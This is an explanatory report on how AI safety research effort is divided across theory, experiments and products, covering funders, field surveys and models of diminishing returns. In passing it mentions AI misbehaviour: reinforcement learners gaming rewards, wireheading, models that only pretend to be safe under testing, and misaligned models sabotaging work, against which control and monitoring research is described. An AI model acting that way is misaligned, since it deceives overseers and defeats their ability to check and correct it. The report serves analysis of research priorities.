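# Portfolio approaches to AI safety research: dividing effort across theory, experiments and products

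## What is a portfolio approach to AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, especially future systems more capable than today's. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The field has many competing lines of research and no agreed way to rank them. A portfolio approach divides the field's people and money among several of these lines instead of backing one, as an investor might buy a few stocks when they can't tell which will rise.

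Funders of AI safety research have to choose between very different kinds of work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for alignment research. The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project. If the whole fund went on grants, it would pay for about 27 projects at the top of that range or 540 at the bottom. The money could go to people who study how neural networks compute their answers, people who prove theorems about ideal agents, or people who train models to misbehave and then try to correct them. Each group has able defenders. No experiment can yet decide between them, because the systems they worry about most do not exist and researchers disagree about what those systems will look like. New researchers face the same choice when they decide what to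 work on.

### The terms

Each of these options is an agenda, meaning a line of research with its own view of the problem, its own methods and its own approach to making AI safer. Agendas also differ in how they produce knowledge.

Theoretical researchers derive safety properties or concepts by argument and proof, without relying on experiments on current models. The standard example is the foundations programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Its researchers studied how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions.

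Empirical work means experimenting on existing AI systems to learn about present or future ones. In one such agenda, researchers build "model organisms", a name that Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* traces to the fruit flies of biology. They create a toy setting in which a real model becomes misaligned, see how easily that happens, and try out remedies. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, values the method because researchers who built the fault themselves know how to check whether a remedy has removed it. He leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods.

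Product-driven research tests an idea about alignment by building a tool that people use. The research lab Ought, which has defended a portfolio approach, did this with Elicit, an assistant for finding and summarising scientific papers. Elicit was based on factored cognition, the idea of splitting a hard question into smaller ones that people or models can answer and check separately.

In economics, the expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The marginal return of an agenda is what one more researcher or dollar adds to it, given what it already has. One agenda can have a higher expected value than another but a lower marginal return. In an invented example, a large agenda has 200 researchers and a 20% chance of solving the problem, while a small one has four researchers and a 5% chance. The large agenda has four times the expected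 value. But if one more researcher would raise the large agenda's chance by 0.01 percentage points and the small agenda's by 0.5, that researcher would do fifty times as much good in the small one.

### Krakovna's coverage criterion

Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on risks from AI, gave an early statement of the portfolio idea in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). She started from the fact that nobody knows the design, algorithms or objectives of the systems that safety researchers want to make safe, so some of the research may turn out useless. At least some teams are more likely to be right if they work from different assumptions. She then sorted the assumptions, which is the most useful part of the piece because it shows how they can differ.

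Krakovna gave the most space to assumptions about how similar future AI will be to present systems. Some researchers expect the remaining breakthroughs to combine and improve existing components, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did. They should expect today's safety problems to return in worse form. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, already find ways to collect the reward without doing the task, and a more capable agent of the same type would find cleverer ones. For these researchers, experimenting on current systems is the obvious choice. Others expect future AI to work differently, so they have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles or to look for alternative designs that would be safe. Krakovna placed industry researchers closer than MIRI to the view that future AI will be similar. She added that tests on current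 systems might teach something general even if future systems are different, so doubting the similarity is not by itself a reason to stop experimenting.

Her remaining dimensions concern the solution more than the system:

- **Level of abstraction.** To get human values into a machine, researchers can write down explicit ethical constraints, or they can give the machine a more abstract procedure for working out what people value. Krakovna suggested mixing the two, with explicit rules for obvious and stable preferences ("breathable air") and the abstract method for contested ones ("fairness").
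- **Specifying or learning a goal.** One paper she cited formalised an AI's impact on the world by breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables. Another used human feedback to teach a system to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise and hard to define. She wanted both, since she doubted that direct definition would work alone but thought it could show what the learning is trying to approximate.
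- **Modularity.** A future AI might be one unified agent, or many separately trained parts, some of which can check the others.

She concluded from this map that a line of work is worthwhile, from a portfolio perspective, if it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions. Her example was MIRI, whose research she considered somewhat controversial but "quite useful" to the field because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She used the same criterion to identify gaps: less common learning algorithms (such as evolution strategies), modular systems, more abstract work on the side effects of an AI's actions, and more experiments on wireheading, where a system interferes with its own reward. She wanted grantmakers to fill such gaps deliberately, and even suggested a lottery among good proposals.

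The argument for coverage, meaning that somebody should work on each reasonable assumption, depends on which assumptions are reasonable. When only one agenda relies on an assumption, other researchers may have overlooked it or may have examined it and found it bad, and a count of who works on what does not distinguish these cases. Coverage also doesn't determine whether three people or three hundred should work on each assumption. To decide that, a funder needs probabilities and marginal returns, which Krakovna did not try to estimate. Her map also dates from 2017, so it shows MIRI as it was then and predates the large language models on which most empirical researchers now experiment.

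### Anthropic's portfolio of scenarios

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, builds its portfolio around a different uncertainty, which is how hard the problem will turn out to be. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. The main remaining dangers are misuse, familiar faults such as toxic output, and disruption to jobs and the international balance of power. In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large enough scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control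 or instil values in a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

The company set out to develop better techniques for making AI systems safe and better tests of how safe they are. Both are useful however hard the problem turns out to be. If it is easy, the techniques help developers train useful systems and the tests show that these are safe. If it is hard but soluble, the techniques may avert catastrophe, and the tests are needed to establish that the remaining risk is low. If it is insoluble, the techniques' failure is itself a warning, and the tests provide evidence to convince everyone else to stop.

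Anthropic aims mainly at the intermediate scenario, because safety research is most likely to change the outcome there. Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had described this kind of reasoning in a talk about preparing for different arrival dates of advanced AI. Researchers consider both how likely a scenario is and how much leverage they have over it, meaning roughly how much a year of their work would affect the outcome if that scenario turned out to be real. A scenario in which things go well regardless may therefore deserve little safety research, even if it is the most likely one.

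The scenarios are hard to tell apart. Anthropic conceded that the most pessimistic ones might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes even very hard tests may be safe, or it may only be pretending to be. Anthropic therefore made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. The company thought that interpretability might distinguish the two cases and that other approaches almost certainly could not.

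Compared with Krakovna's portfolio, Anthropic's covers many degrees of difficulty but mostly one way of working. Anthropic sees a place for theory but expects empirically grounded research to matter most, and it thinks much of this research requires the largest models. That is a defensible bet for one company, but by Krakovna's criterion it leaves other groups to cover the assumptions under which lessons from today's models would not carry over.

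Anthropic does not appear to have revised the essay, which in July 2026 still carried its original date, 8 March 2023. The company's main division of labour has also changed little. In 2023 it distinguished "alignment capabilities" (new ways of training models to behave well) from "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work and where they fail). In late 2026 its team page, *Alignment*, listed "alignment training" and "evaluation and oversight".

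The policy around the research has changed. The 2023 essay announced plans for public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards. Anthropic made such a pledge that year and dropped it in February 2026, as Futurism reported in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. The company argued that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that by Anthropic's own text the company should act as though a pessimistic scenario may be real, and concludes that employees should treat it more like a normal AI company racing for capabilities. The post is right to focus on the pessimistic scenario, because it is the one that would require a company to give up its main business, and so gives outsiders the most reason to compare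 conduct with stated intentions. The record is mixed. In October 2026 Anthropic added to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, a plan to publish options for governments to target the pace of AI development, or else to explain why it had decided against it.

In the same update, the company retired the roadmap's alignment goal while it spends "more time reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment". So even a single organisation with full access to its own models still faces the ranking problem.

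The evidence since 2023 has not shown which scenario is correct either. Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned. He has also lowered his estimate of the chance that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, will cause catastrophic misalignment on its own, from 5–10% to 1–5%. But he argues that the hard cases have not arrived yet. People can still check models' work by reading it, and developers have done little training on long real-world tasks, where gathering resources and power would help a model succeed. He therefore still assigns substantial probability to the difficult scenarios.

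### The field, the researcher and the safeguards

People use the language of portfolios and diversification for three different things, and an argument about one of them often fails for another.

Krakovna was writing about how a field divides its effort, and most funders who invoke the idea mean the same thing. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project in February 2026, arguing that alignment research must "scale diversity" and that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. In the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese called for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

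A varied field usually works better when individual researchers specialise. *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts "be more willing to specialise" and "spread out more" under the same portfolio heading. Cotton-Barratt likewise advised that most projects should have one main scenario in mind, because people who look only for things that are good in every scenario may miss the best opportunities in each. He also wanted them to check that their work does no damage in other scenarios. For example, someone who announces that AI will certainly arrive in five years may help if that is true, but if it takes 25, fewer people will listen the next time.

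Coordination can even change which job is the right choice for one person. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, Carlie would produce 7 units of impact in outreach and 2 in research, and Dave 4 in outreach and 1 in research. Each does better in outreach, but if the two jobs need one person each, Dave should take research, since that gives a total of 8 instead of 6. Dave has a comparative advantage in research because he is worse than Carlie at both jobs, but by less in research. Real researchers don't have these numbers and must guess both their own impact and what others will do.

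Stacking safeguards on one AI system is also different. Anthropic protects its most capable models against misuse for chemical and biological weapons with classifiers that screen for dangerous content, access controls for exempted users, and continual searches for ways around both. These safeguards all run on the same model at the same time. If one safeguard lets through 10% of attacks and a second independently lets through 10%, together they let through 1%. Krakovna's suggestion about breathable air is a small example of stacking, because a system whose general notion of harm omitted air pollution would still have the explicit rule.

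Having many safeguards on a model doesn't mean the research field is diverse. A developer could run five monitors that all came from one research agenda, and a field could support ten agendas while developers adopt the results of only one. Some work belongs to both the research portfolio and the set of safeguards. Control research, for example, looks for ways to stop a misaligned model from sabotaging the work it does, and Hubinger regards it as "a second layer of defense" in case attempts to align the model fail. It competes with interpretability and theory for researchers and money, and its methods run alongside theirs on the finished system.

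## How is the effort divided today?

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the most complete public survey of the field. The consultancy sorted work published in the twelve months to 30 November 2025 into about 70 agendas and guessed how many people work on most of them. This appears to be the latest edition.

The compilers gathered more than 3,000 links from preprints that mention AI alignment or AI safety, the papers of about 120 known safety researchers, newsletters, a year of Twitter, and the two web forums where much of the field publishes (the Alignment Forum and LessWrong). A language model first sorted the links, and people then checked the results by hand. The review includes about 800 links, up from about 300 in the 2024 edition and 200 in 2023, though part of the increase comes from a more thorough search. The compilers call the review shallow because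 they are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent about two hours on each.

The review was published with some errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out that the three papers listed there had invented titles and that a critique of the agenda did not seem to exist. The titles have since been corrected, and the links to the papers were already right. This kind of error therefore has little effect on a count of papers, but it is a reason to check any single entry before relying on it.

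The bigger problem is that the compilers used only public information. They admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write up as a paper, so they probably undercount early-stage theory and unpublished work inside companies. They also set aside policy, misuse, and some work close to products, such as automated cybersecurity.

### Theory, experiments and products

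Arb Research separates black-box work, which studies or changes a model's behaviour from outside, from white-box work, which looks at its internals. It lists theory, evaluations and a few smaller categories under separate headings. The table regroups the agendas into theory, empirical work and products. The grouping and the sums are this report's own.

| Group | What it includes | Staff (sum of estimates) | Listed outputs |
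|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical models of agents, concepts and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) | 15–75 | 65 |
| Mixed theory and engineering | Systems with formal safety guarantees; alignment of many interacting AIs | 50–180 | 75 |
| Empirical: interpretability | Examining a network's internal parts | 380–930 | 202 |
| Empirical: evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities and deception; deliberate attacks on models | 360 or more | 183 |
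| Empirical: other | Control, monitoring, training data, studies of model behaviour, AI supervising AI | 220–870 | 193 |
| Products | Tuning and safeguarding of commercial models; tools for inspecting AI | 600 or more | 54 |

The staff column can count the same person under several agendas, so its ranges don't add up to a headcount. It also leaves out five agendas: agent foundations, debate, assistance games, character training, and the written specifications that companies train models to follow. Leaving out agent foundations affects the theory row most, since MIRI became known for that kind of work.

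Many of the underlying estimates span a tenfold range. Control research, for example, is estimated to have between 5 and 50 full-time staff, so one new recruit would increase the agenda's staff by 20% at the low end and 2% at the high end. That range is too wide for anyone trying to work out the marginal return of joining.

Theory accounts for at most about 4% of the listed staff, even if we take the top of its range and the bottom of every other range, but it produces 8% of the papers. Product work has at least 600 staff and only 54 papers. This is probably because teams that tune commercial models spend their time shipping them, while theorists mostly produce papers. Measuring the portfolio by papers instead of staff therefore makes theory look larger and product work much smaller.

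Most of the product row is a single agenda, which Arb Research calls iterative alignment. It means repeatedly adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, as the post-training teams at most large AI companies do. The estimate for its full-time staff is more than 500, "in some sense". According to the review, the case for this agenda depends on many hopeful assumptions, including that useful abilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that a model will not easily deceive people on its first attempt. Yet the compilers judge that at least 24 of the 70 or so agendas are meant for pessimistic or worst-case versions of the problem. In terms of Anthropic's three scenarios, a large share of the agendas are meant for the case where alignment is hard, while the largest group of staff does work that is enough only if alignment is fairly easy.

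"Products" in the table also covers much more than product-driven research. No agenda in the review is clearly product-driven in the way Ought's work on Elicit was. The closest is probably that of Transluce, a non-profit that releases open tools for explaining what AI systems do. The review estimates that 15 to 30 people work on that agenda. The compilers excluded some product work, so they may have missed other cases.

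Within empirical work, the paper counts partly reflect which methods produce papers easily. Deliberate attacks on current models account for 57 outputs, more than any other agenda. Sparse coding, a family of interpretability methods that break a network's activity into separate features a person can name, is second with 44. Those 44 appeared in the same year that Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it was giving the method lower priority, so paper counts can stay high for a while after a leading group changes its priorities.

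### Counting by organisation

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses organisations as its unit, which avoids most of the double counting. It estimates that 67 active organisations have about 600 full-time technical staff, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. About 500 more people work on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical staff grew by about 21% a year, close to Arb Research's figure of 20% for the field.

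Adding up the organisations by category gives 122 people in interpretability and 100 in evaluations. The largest category, with 190 people, is a miscellaneous one, mostly empirical work. Agent foundations has eight people, at three small organisations. The Alignment Research Center, which the table lists as theoretical, adds four. That makes twelve theorists out of 604, or 2%, so theory, at least, is roughly the same size in both counts.

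MIRI, Krakovna's example of useful coverage, is no longer among the twelve. The technical table lists it as closed in 2024, and the non-technical table lists it as an advocacy organisation with a staff of five. By her criterion, this is a loss of coverage unless the remaining groups now work from the same assumptions, which can't be determined from a headcount.

The totals are less precise than they look. For each organisation, the author looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made a self-described intuitive guess. The author also put each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety-related teams there, including ones for control, evaluations and model welfare.

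The company figures are probably too low. The analysis lists 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised by how small the Anthropic and DeepMind numbers were. The author replied that the count covers teams working full-time on technical safety and may miss the many staff who spend only part of their time on it. A third commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and argued that the true current total might therefore be 50–100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200. The inference is fair, though the author attributed part of the revision to a simpler model, which assigns each organisation its present size for every year since its founding.

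Much of the gap between the two sources comes from how they define a safety researcher. Companies employ most of the field if post-training teams are included, but if only dedicated research teams count, the four large developers in the organisational table (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) have 90 of its 604 people. Under either definition, safety researchers are a small share of these companies' staff. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of the total at each of the five big developers it covers, and less than 1% at one.

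### Money, computing and the safety label

Staff numbers include a theorist and an experimenter who uses thousands of chips as one person each. Their costs are very different, but no public source shows by how much. Arb Research does not collate public funding figures. It cites £1.3 billion of explicit spending for Google DeepMind in 2024, but that figure covers all the laboratory's work and excludes most of the real cost, such as the computing for its Gemini models. Since theory needs little computing, its share of the money is probably even smaller than its share of the people.

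Companies also differ in how much of their research they make public. Google DeepMind has published a long account of its approach, and Anthropic has published several shorter ones. OpenAI had no public alignment agenda when the review came out, and much of its public safety work was in the 60-page documents that accompany its models. One of these companies may have a team working on an agenda that looks neglected from outside, so an outside researcher who takes it up could spend a year repeating unpublished work.

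Some staff counts for safety research are inflated because they include commercially useful work. One agenda uses AI-generated data to train models towards better behaviour (50–150 staff), and another improves the quality of human feedback (20–50). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta fund both. Cleaner feedback makes a chatbot more pleasant and easier to sell whether or not it reduces any serious danger, so these companies would have reason to fund much of this work anyway. Some researchers see the overlap as an advantage. AE Studio, with about 15 people on its agenda, looks for methods that improve both alignment and ability, on the theory that developers will adopt them without being pushed. But a funder who wants to know what its own money would add should discount work that would go ahead regardless, and the counts don't separate it out.

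The counts also don't measure quality, since they give a theorem and a jailbreak benchmark the same weight. The review lists six outputs from the three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both humans and AI systems. Whether those six are worth more than the 57 on attacking models depends on whether the theory ever works.

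### How a company chooses

Inside companies, managers decide which teams to set up and how much computing power they get, but they may have less say over what individuals do. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." He was talking about researchers in general and may have had reasons to play down his influence, but his remark is a reason not to assume that a company's division of effort was planned.

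The most detailed public reasoning comes from Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) compare approaches that could provide strong and general theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time with more improvised, empirical ones that have "rough edges" but are available sooner. They base their choice on their stated beliefs about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

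They find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach that developers could put in place quickly if necessary. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way companies already train models. They also expect progress to be roughly continuous, without big jumps in ability from small increases in computing or research effort. If so, a safety method only has to work for the next few steps up in scale, rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems, and researchers can test and repair it along the way.

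Two further assumptions affect which empirical work they choose. First, they see no barrier that would stop AI at human level. People will struggle to supervise systems that outperform them, so the approach uses AI systems to help with the supervision. Second, they think automated research could greatly speed up progress and leave people little time to react, in which case AI might also have to take over some of the safety work.

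Shah and colleagues also narrow the range of dangers they address. They give priority to those where they can foresee how the necessary abilities might arise, and leave drifting goals and novel risks from superintelligence for later. They exclude two broader classes of harm: honest mistakes by an AI, which they think ordinary engineering practice can mostly handle, and harm from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, which a single developer can do little about. The paper therefore covers misuse and misalignment. Against misalignment, they propose to train the model well and, in case that fails, to monitor it and restrict its access as if it were an untrusted employee.

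This is a sensible way for a developer to choose, and it lets outsiders see where they would disagree. Theory loses out mainly because of assumptions about when AGI will arrive and whether progress will be continuous. If AGI takes until 2050, slow work on general guarantees has time to produce results, and if abilities jump, methods tuned to the next few steps may fail without warning. Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and expect it to change. But Anthropic also expects empirical research to matter most, so two of the largest employers of safety researchers lean towards empirical work. Google DeepMind still supports some theory. Arb Research names it as a funder of game-theoretic work on how several AI systems would interact, and a Google DeepMind researcher co-wrote a new theoretical protocol for debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can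 judge who is right.

### The outside funders

Researchers outside the companies depend mostly on philanthropy and government. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds the widest range of agendas. It supports at least 26 of the 70 or so agendas in the review, from evaluations and interpretability to systems with formal guarantees. During the review's year it also ran a call for technical proposals, with $40 million on offer across 21 research areas. Inviting proposals in so many areas at once is a portfolio approach in practice, although the total on offer doesn't show how the money was finally divided.

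Coefficient Giving also paid for the 2025 review. Earlier, Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* recorded a $5,000 grant to update the 2023 edition. So one funder supports both a large part of the field and the main public description of it. There is no sign that this affected the estimates, but it would be better if someone else funded a second review.

Smaller philanthropic and public funders support some of the less common agendas. Four funders support the three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another philanthropic funder), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the UK AI Security Institute. A lack of willing funders therefore does not explain why this group is so small.

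The Alignment Project, the main new public source of funding, started on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The UK government reported that the total had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. About a fifth of the money comes from a company whose models the funded researchers may criticise. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, the fund is worth about $36 million, a little less than Coefficient Giving's call.

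The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, but it is unclear how much of the fund they used. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives £27 million as the total funding, while the project's website, which the institute also runs, puts the first round's awards alone at over £27 million. If the website is correct, the average grant was about £450,000. The government announced a second round at the same time as the first grants, and Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, expected it to open in summer 2026.

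Griffin also reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so roughly one in thirteen succeeded. Some of the rejected applications were no doubt weak, but their number is evidence that many more people would work on alignment, if paid, than the organisational count includes.

The UK government's priority questions for applicants to the fund ask how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which is the aim of control research, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The call was open to people with no background in alignment, and the chosen projects include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The institute's own researchers also work on theory. They try to prove that a safety procedure would work in the limit, given good enough data and enough training, and Arb Research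 estimates that 5 to 10 people work on this. Theorists are scarce elsewhere, so even a few of the 60 grants could noticeably enlarge the theoretical part of the field.

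## Why not put everyone on the most promising approach?

Few people work on theory, so a few grants would enlarge the field, but that doesn't make those grants a good use of money. Suppose a funder thinks one agenda has a 40% chance of solving the alignment problem and another has a 20% chance. It seems odd to pay anyone to work on the second when the same money could go to the first. Supporters of the portfolio approach need to answer this objection, and the most familiar answer is bad.

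### The analogy with finance

The familiar argument for spreading effort comes from investment. Someone who puts all her savings into the one share she expects to do best is ruined if the company fails, so it is safer to buy several. By the same argument, a research field that puts everyone on the agenda with the highest expected value has nothing left if that agenda fails. Individuals can still specialise, provided that they don't all choose the same agenda.

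Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible results around the average, and accept a somewhat lower average return in exchange. That is reasonable for someone with savings, because losing everything would hurt her more than doubling her money would help. Safety researchers, to simplify a good deal, face only two outcomes, an AI catastrophe or no catastrophe, and their goal is to make the second as likely as possible. If one way of dividing the field gives a 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a more varied one gives 35%, the varied one has lower variance (0.2275 against 0.24, since the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p)). That is no reason to choose it, because it makes catastrophe more likely.

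Real outcomes come in degrees, and it is reasonable to give the worst ones extra weight. But a funder can't tell from this whether spreading effort across approaches or concentrating it is better at preventing them.

A portfolio therefore has to raise the probability of success itself. It might do so because each extra researcher adds less to an agenda that already has many, so some would do more good elsewhere. It might also do so by letting the field learn from early work on several agendas which one deserves most of its people.

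### Diminishing returns

Imagine a field of 100 researchers and two agendas, A and B, either of which would be enough on its own. Let p_A be the chance that A succeeds and p_B the chance that B does, each depending on how many people work on it. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

because (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) is the chance that both fail. For any number of agendas the formula is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i(n_i)), where n_i is the number of people on agenda i and ∏ means multiplying all the chances of failure together. Independence is a strong assumption, since agendas that fail under the same conditions are poor backups for each other.

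Now give the agendas these invented returns, where n is the number of researchers:

- p_A(n) = 0.4(1 − e^(−n/40))
- p_B(n) = 0.2(1 − e^(−n/40))

Agenda A's chance of success rises towards a ceiling of 40% as researchers join, and agenda B's rises towards 20%. The first 40 researchers bring an agenda 63% of the way to its ceiling, and the next 40 close 63% of the remaining gap.

With all 100 people on A, the chance of success is 36.7%. Moving 30 of them to B raises it to 40.1%, the highest of any split. A's chance falls by less than four percentage points, because those 30 people were adding little there. B's chance rises from zero to almost 11%, although B's success only matters when A fails. The funder doesn't need to get the proportions exactly right, since even a 50/50 split gives 38.7%. Moving the first ten people brings more than half of the possible gain.

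The split helps, even though B remains less promising than A, because the hundredth researcher on A raises the overall chance by about 0.08 percentage points, while the same person would raise it by 0.31 as the first researcher on B. People should keep moving from A to B until one more researcher would add the same to either agenda. This happens at 70/30, where one more researcher on either would add about 0.16 points. In symbols, the condition is p_A′(1 − p_B) = p_B′(1 − p_A), where the prime marks the rate at which an agenda's chance rises with its staff.

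If A stays as it is, B could be a good deal worse and should still get its first researcher, as long as its ceiling is above about 5%. Whether to split researchers between the two agendas also depends on the size of the field. With fewer than about 40 researchers, everyone should work on A, even if B's ceiling is 20%, because A isn't crowded yet.

Nobody has measured how returns change as real research agendas grow, so funders have to rely on judgement. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025 that his own area is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though it still needs people. His view of the marginal returns deserves some weight because it goes against his professional interest. But all of AI safety is small compared with machine learning as a whole, so crowding may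 set in much later than a comparison between safety agendas suggests.

### When everyone should work on the same thing

The case for splitting depends on the shape of the returns. The table keeps the 100 researchers and changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance with all 100 on A | Chance with a split |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, as above | 0.367 | 0.401 (70 on A, 30 on B) |
| Constant returns | 0.400 | 0.373 (90 on A, 10 on B) |
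| As above, but an agenda needs at least 60 people | 0.367 | 0.330 (70 on A, 30 on B) |
| As above, but success requires both agendas | 0 | 0.041 (50 on each) |

With constant returns, each researcher adds 0.4 percentage points to A's chance of success or 0.2 to B's. Moving ten people from A to B lowers A's chance by four points and raises B's by two, and part of B's gain is useless because it falls in cases where A succeeds anyway. This overlap makes concentration better even when the agendas are equally good. If each researcher added 0.4 points to either one, putting everyone on a single agenda would give a 40% chance of success, while an even split would give a 36% chance that at least one succeeds.

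Returns can also increase as people join an agenda. A researcher working alone on an agenda has nobody to check her ideas and no shared tools, so the second and third recruits may add more than the first. In the table's third row, an agenda with fewer than 60 people achieves nothing, so a field of 100 can staff only one. Something like this is plausible for alignment, since a half-finished method may not reduce the danger at all. If so, the field should choose the agenda most likely to fit the AI systems developers build, and put everyone on it. This is a more serious argument against a portfolio than the complaint about the finance analogy, because it would mean small, varied efforts are mostly wasted.

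The case for putting everyone on one approach gets weaker as the field grows. With 200 researchers and the same minimum of 60, a 120/80 split gives 0.487, compared with 0.397 for putting everyone on A.

The case for concentration also needs a sharp threshold. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) uses a gentler curve for the same idea. As people join a method, progress is slow at first, speeds up once there is a critical mass, and stops when the method has all the people it can use. Suppose a method can use at most 60 of the 100 researchers. With the same ceilings and independent agendas, putting 60 people on A and 40 on B would give 0.489, because 40 people already take B about three-quarters of the way to its ceiling. Putting everyone on A would give 0.40, since A has no use for the last 40. On this curve, concentration is always best once a single method can use the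 entire workforce.

Anyone who argues that a research agenda needs a critical mass of researchers should also say how much a smaller team would achieve. If a smaller team would achieve nothing, the field should concentrate on one agenda until it has enough researchers for two full teams. If a smaller team would achieve even a modest amount, splitting researchers between two agendas may be better even before then.

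### When success takes more than one agenda

Some agendas depend on each other. A technique for training safe models may be of little use without a test that shows whether it worked, and the test alone doesn't make a model safe. If success requires both A and B, its probability is p_A × p_B, so putting everyone on A guarantees failure.

The best split in that case is 50/50, even though A's ceiling is twice B's. Because the two factors are multiplied, changing either ceiling scales the result of every split by the same proportion. The best split therefore depends only on the shape of the curves, which here is the same for both. Giving A 70% of the people because it looks more promising would lower the result from 0.041 to 0.035.

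Some advocates of diversification apply this reasoning to AI safety as a whole. A technical solution has to exist, it has to be cheap enough to use, the company that builds the most advanced AI has to care about using it, and other developers must not release an unsafe version. They argue that if these factors multiply, working only on the most important one amounts to setting the others to zero.

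That goes too far, because a factor that one funder ignores is zero only if nobody else supplies it. Suppose companies already have 50 people on B for commercial reasons. A funder who put all 100 of her researchers on A would get 0.052, close to the best possible result of 0.057, which she would get by putting 75 on A and 25 on B. Before spreading money over every factor, a funder should ask how much of each would exist anyway.

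### Why researchers may crowd onto one approach

Even when dividing effort is best for a field, its researchers may not do so. Kitcher told a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses it. In the story only the models would have worked, and the chemists "are still working on the problem". Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but together their choices left nobody trying the other method.

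Kitcher's first set of return curves has the same form as the curves for A and B above: p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's ceiling and k measures how quickly it responds to additional people. For simplicity he assumed that the two methods can't both succeed. If N is the total number of researchers, the best number for the first method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where ln is the natural logarithm. The community should split whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. In words, a split is more likely to be right when the workforce is large, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when their prospects are close. For agendas A and B, the formula puts 64 people on A and 36 on B, and the chance of success is 0.438. B gets six more people than it did when the agendas were independent, because B's successes no longer overlap with A's.

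Kitcher then asked whether less noble motives would do better. He imagined chemists who only want to win a prize, which each user of the successful method has an equal chance of winning. Each chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so some chemists leave a method when it gets crowded. With the numbers for A and B, they would settle at 85 on A and 15 on B. That raises the chance of success from 0.367 to 0.415, about two-thirds of the available gain, without anyone directing them.

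This mechanism doesn't always work. If a method needs a critical mass of researchers, the first person to switch gains nothing, and in a large community everyone can stay on the favourite. Kitcher's remedy was to have laboratory directors move whole groups at once. Likewise, if an AI safety funder backs one person on an unfashionable agenda and the work fails, the reason may be only that one person was not enough. Funding a team of ten would give the agenda a fair trial.

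Competition can also produce too much research of the same kind. In the simple probability model used in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but competing firms may do more of it than is good for society.

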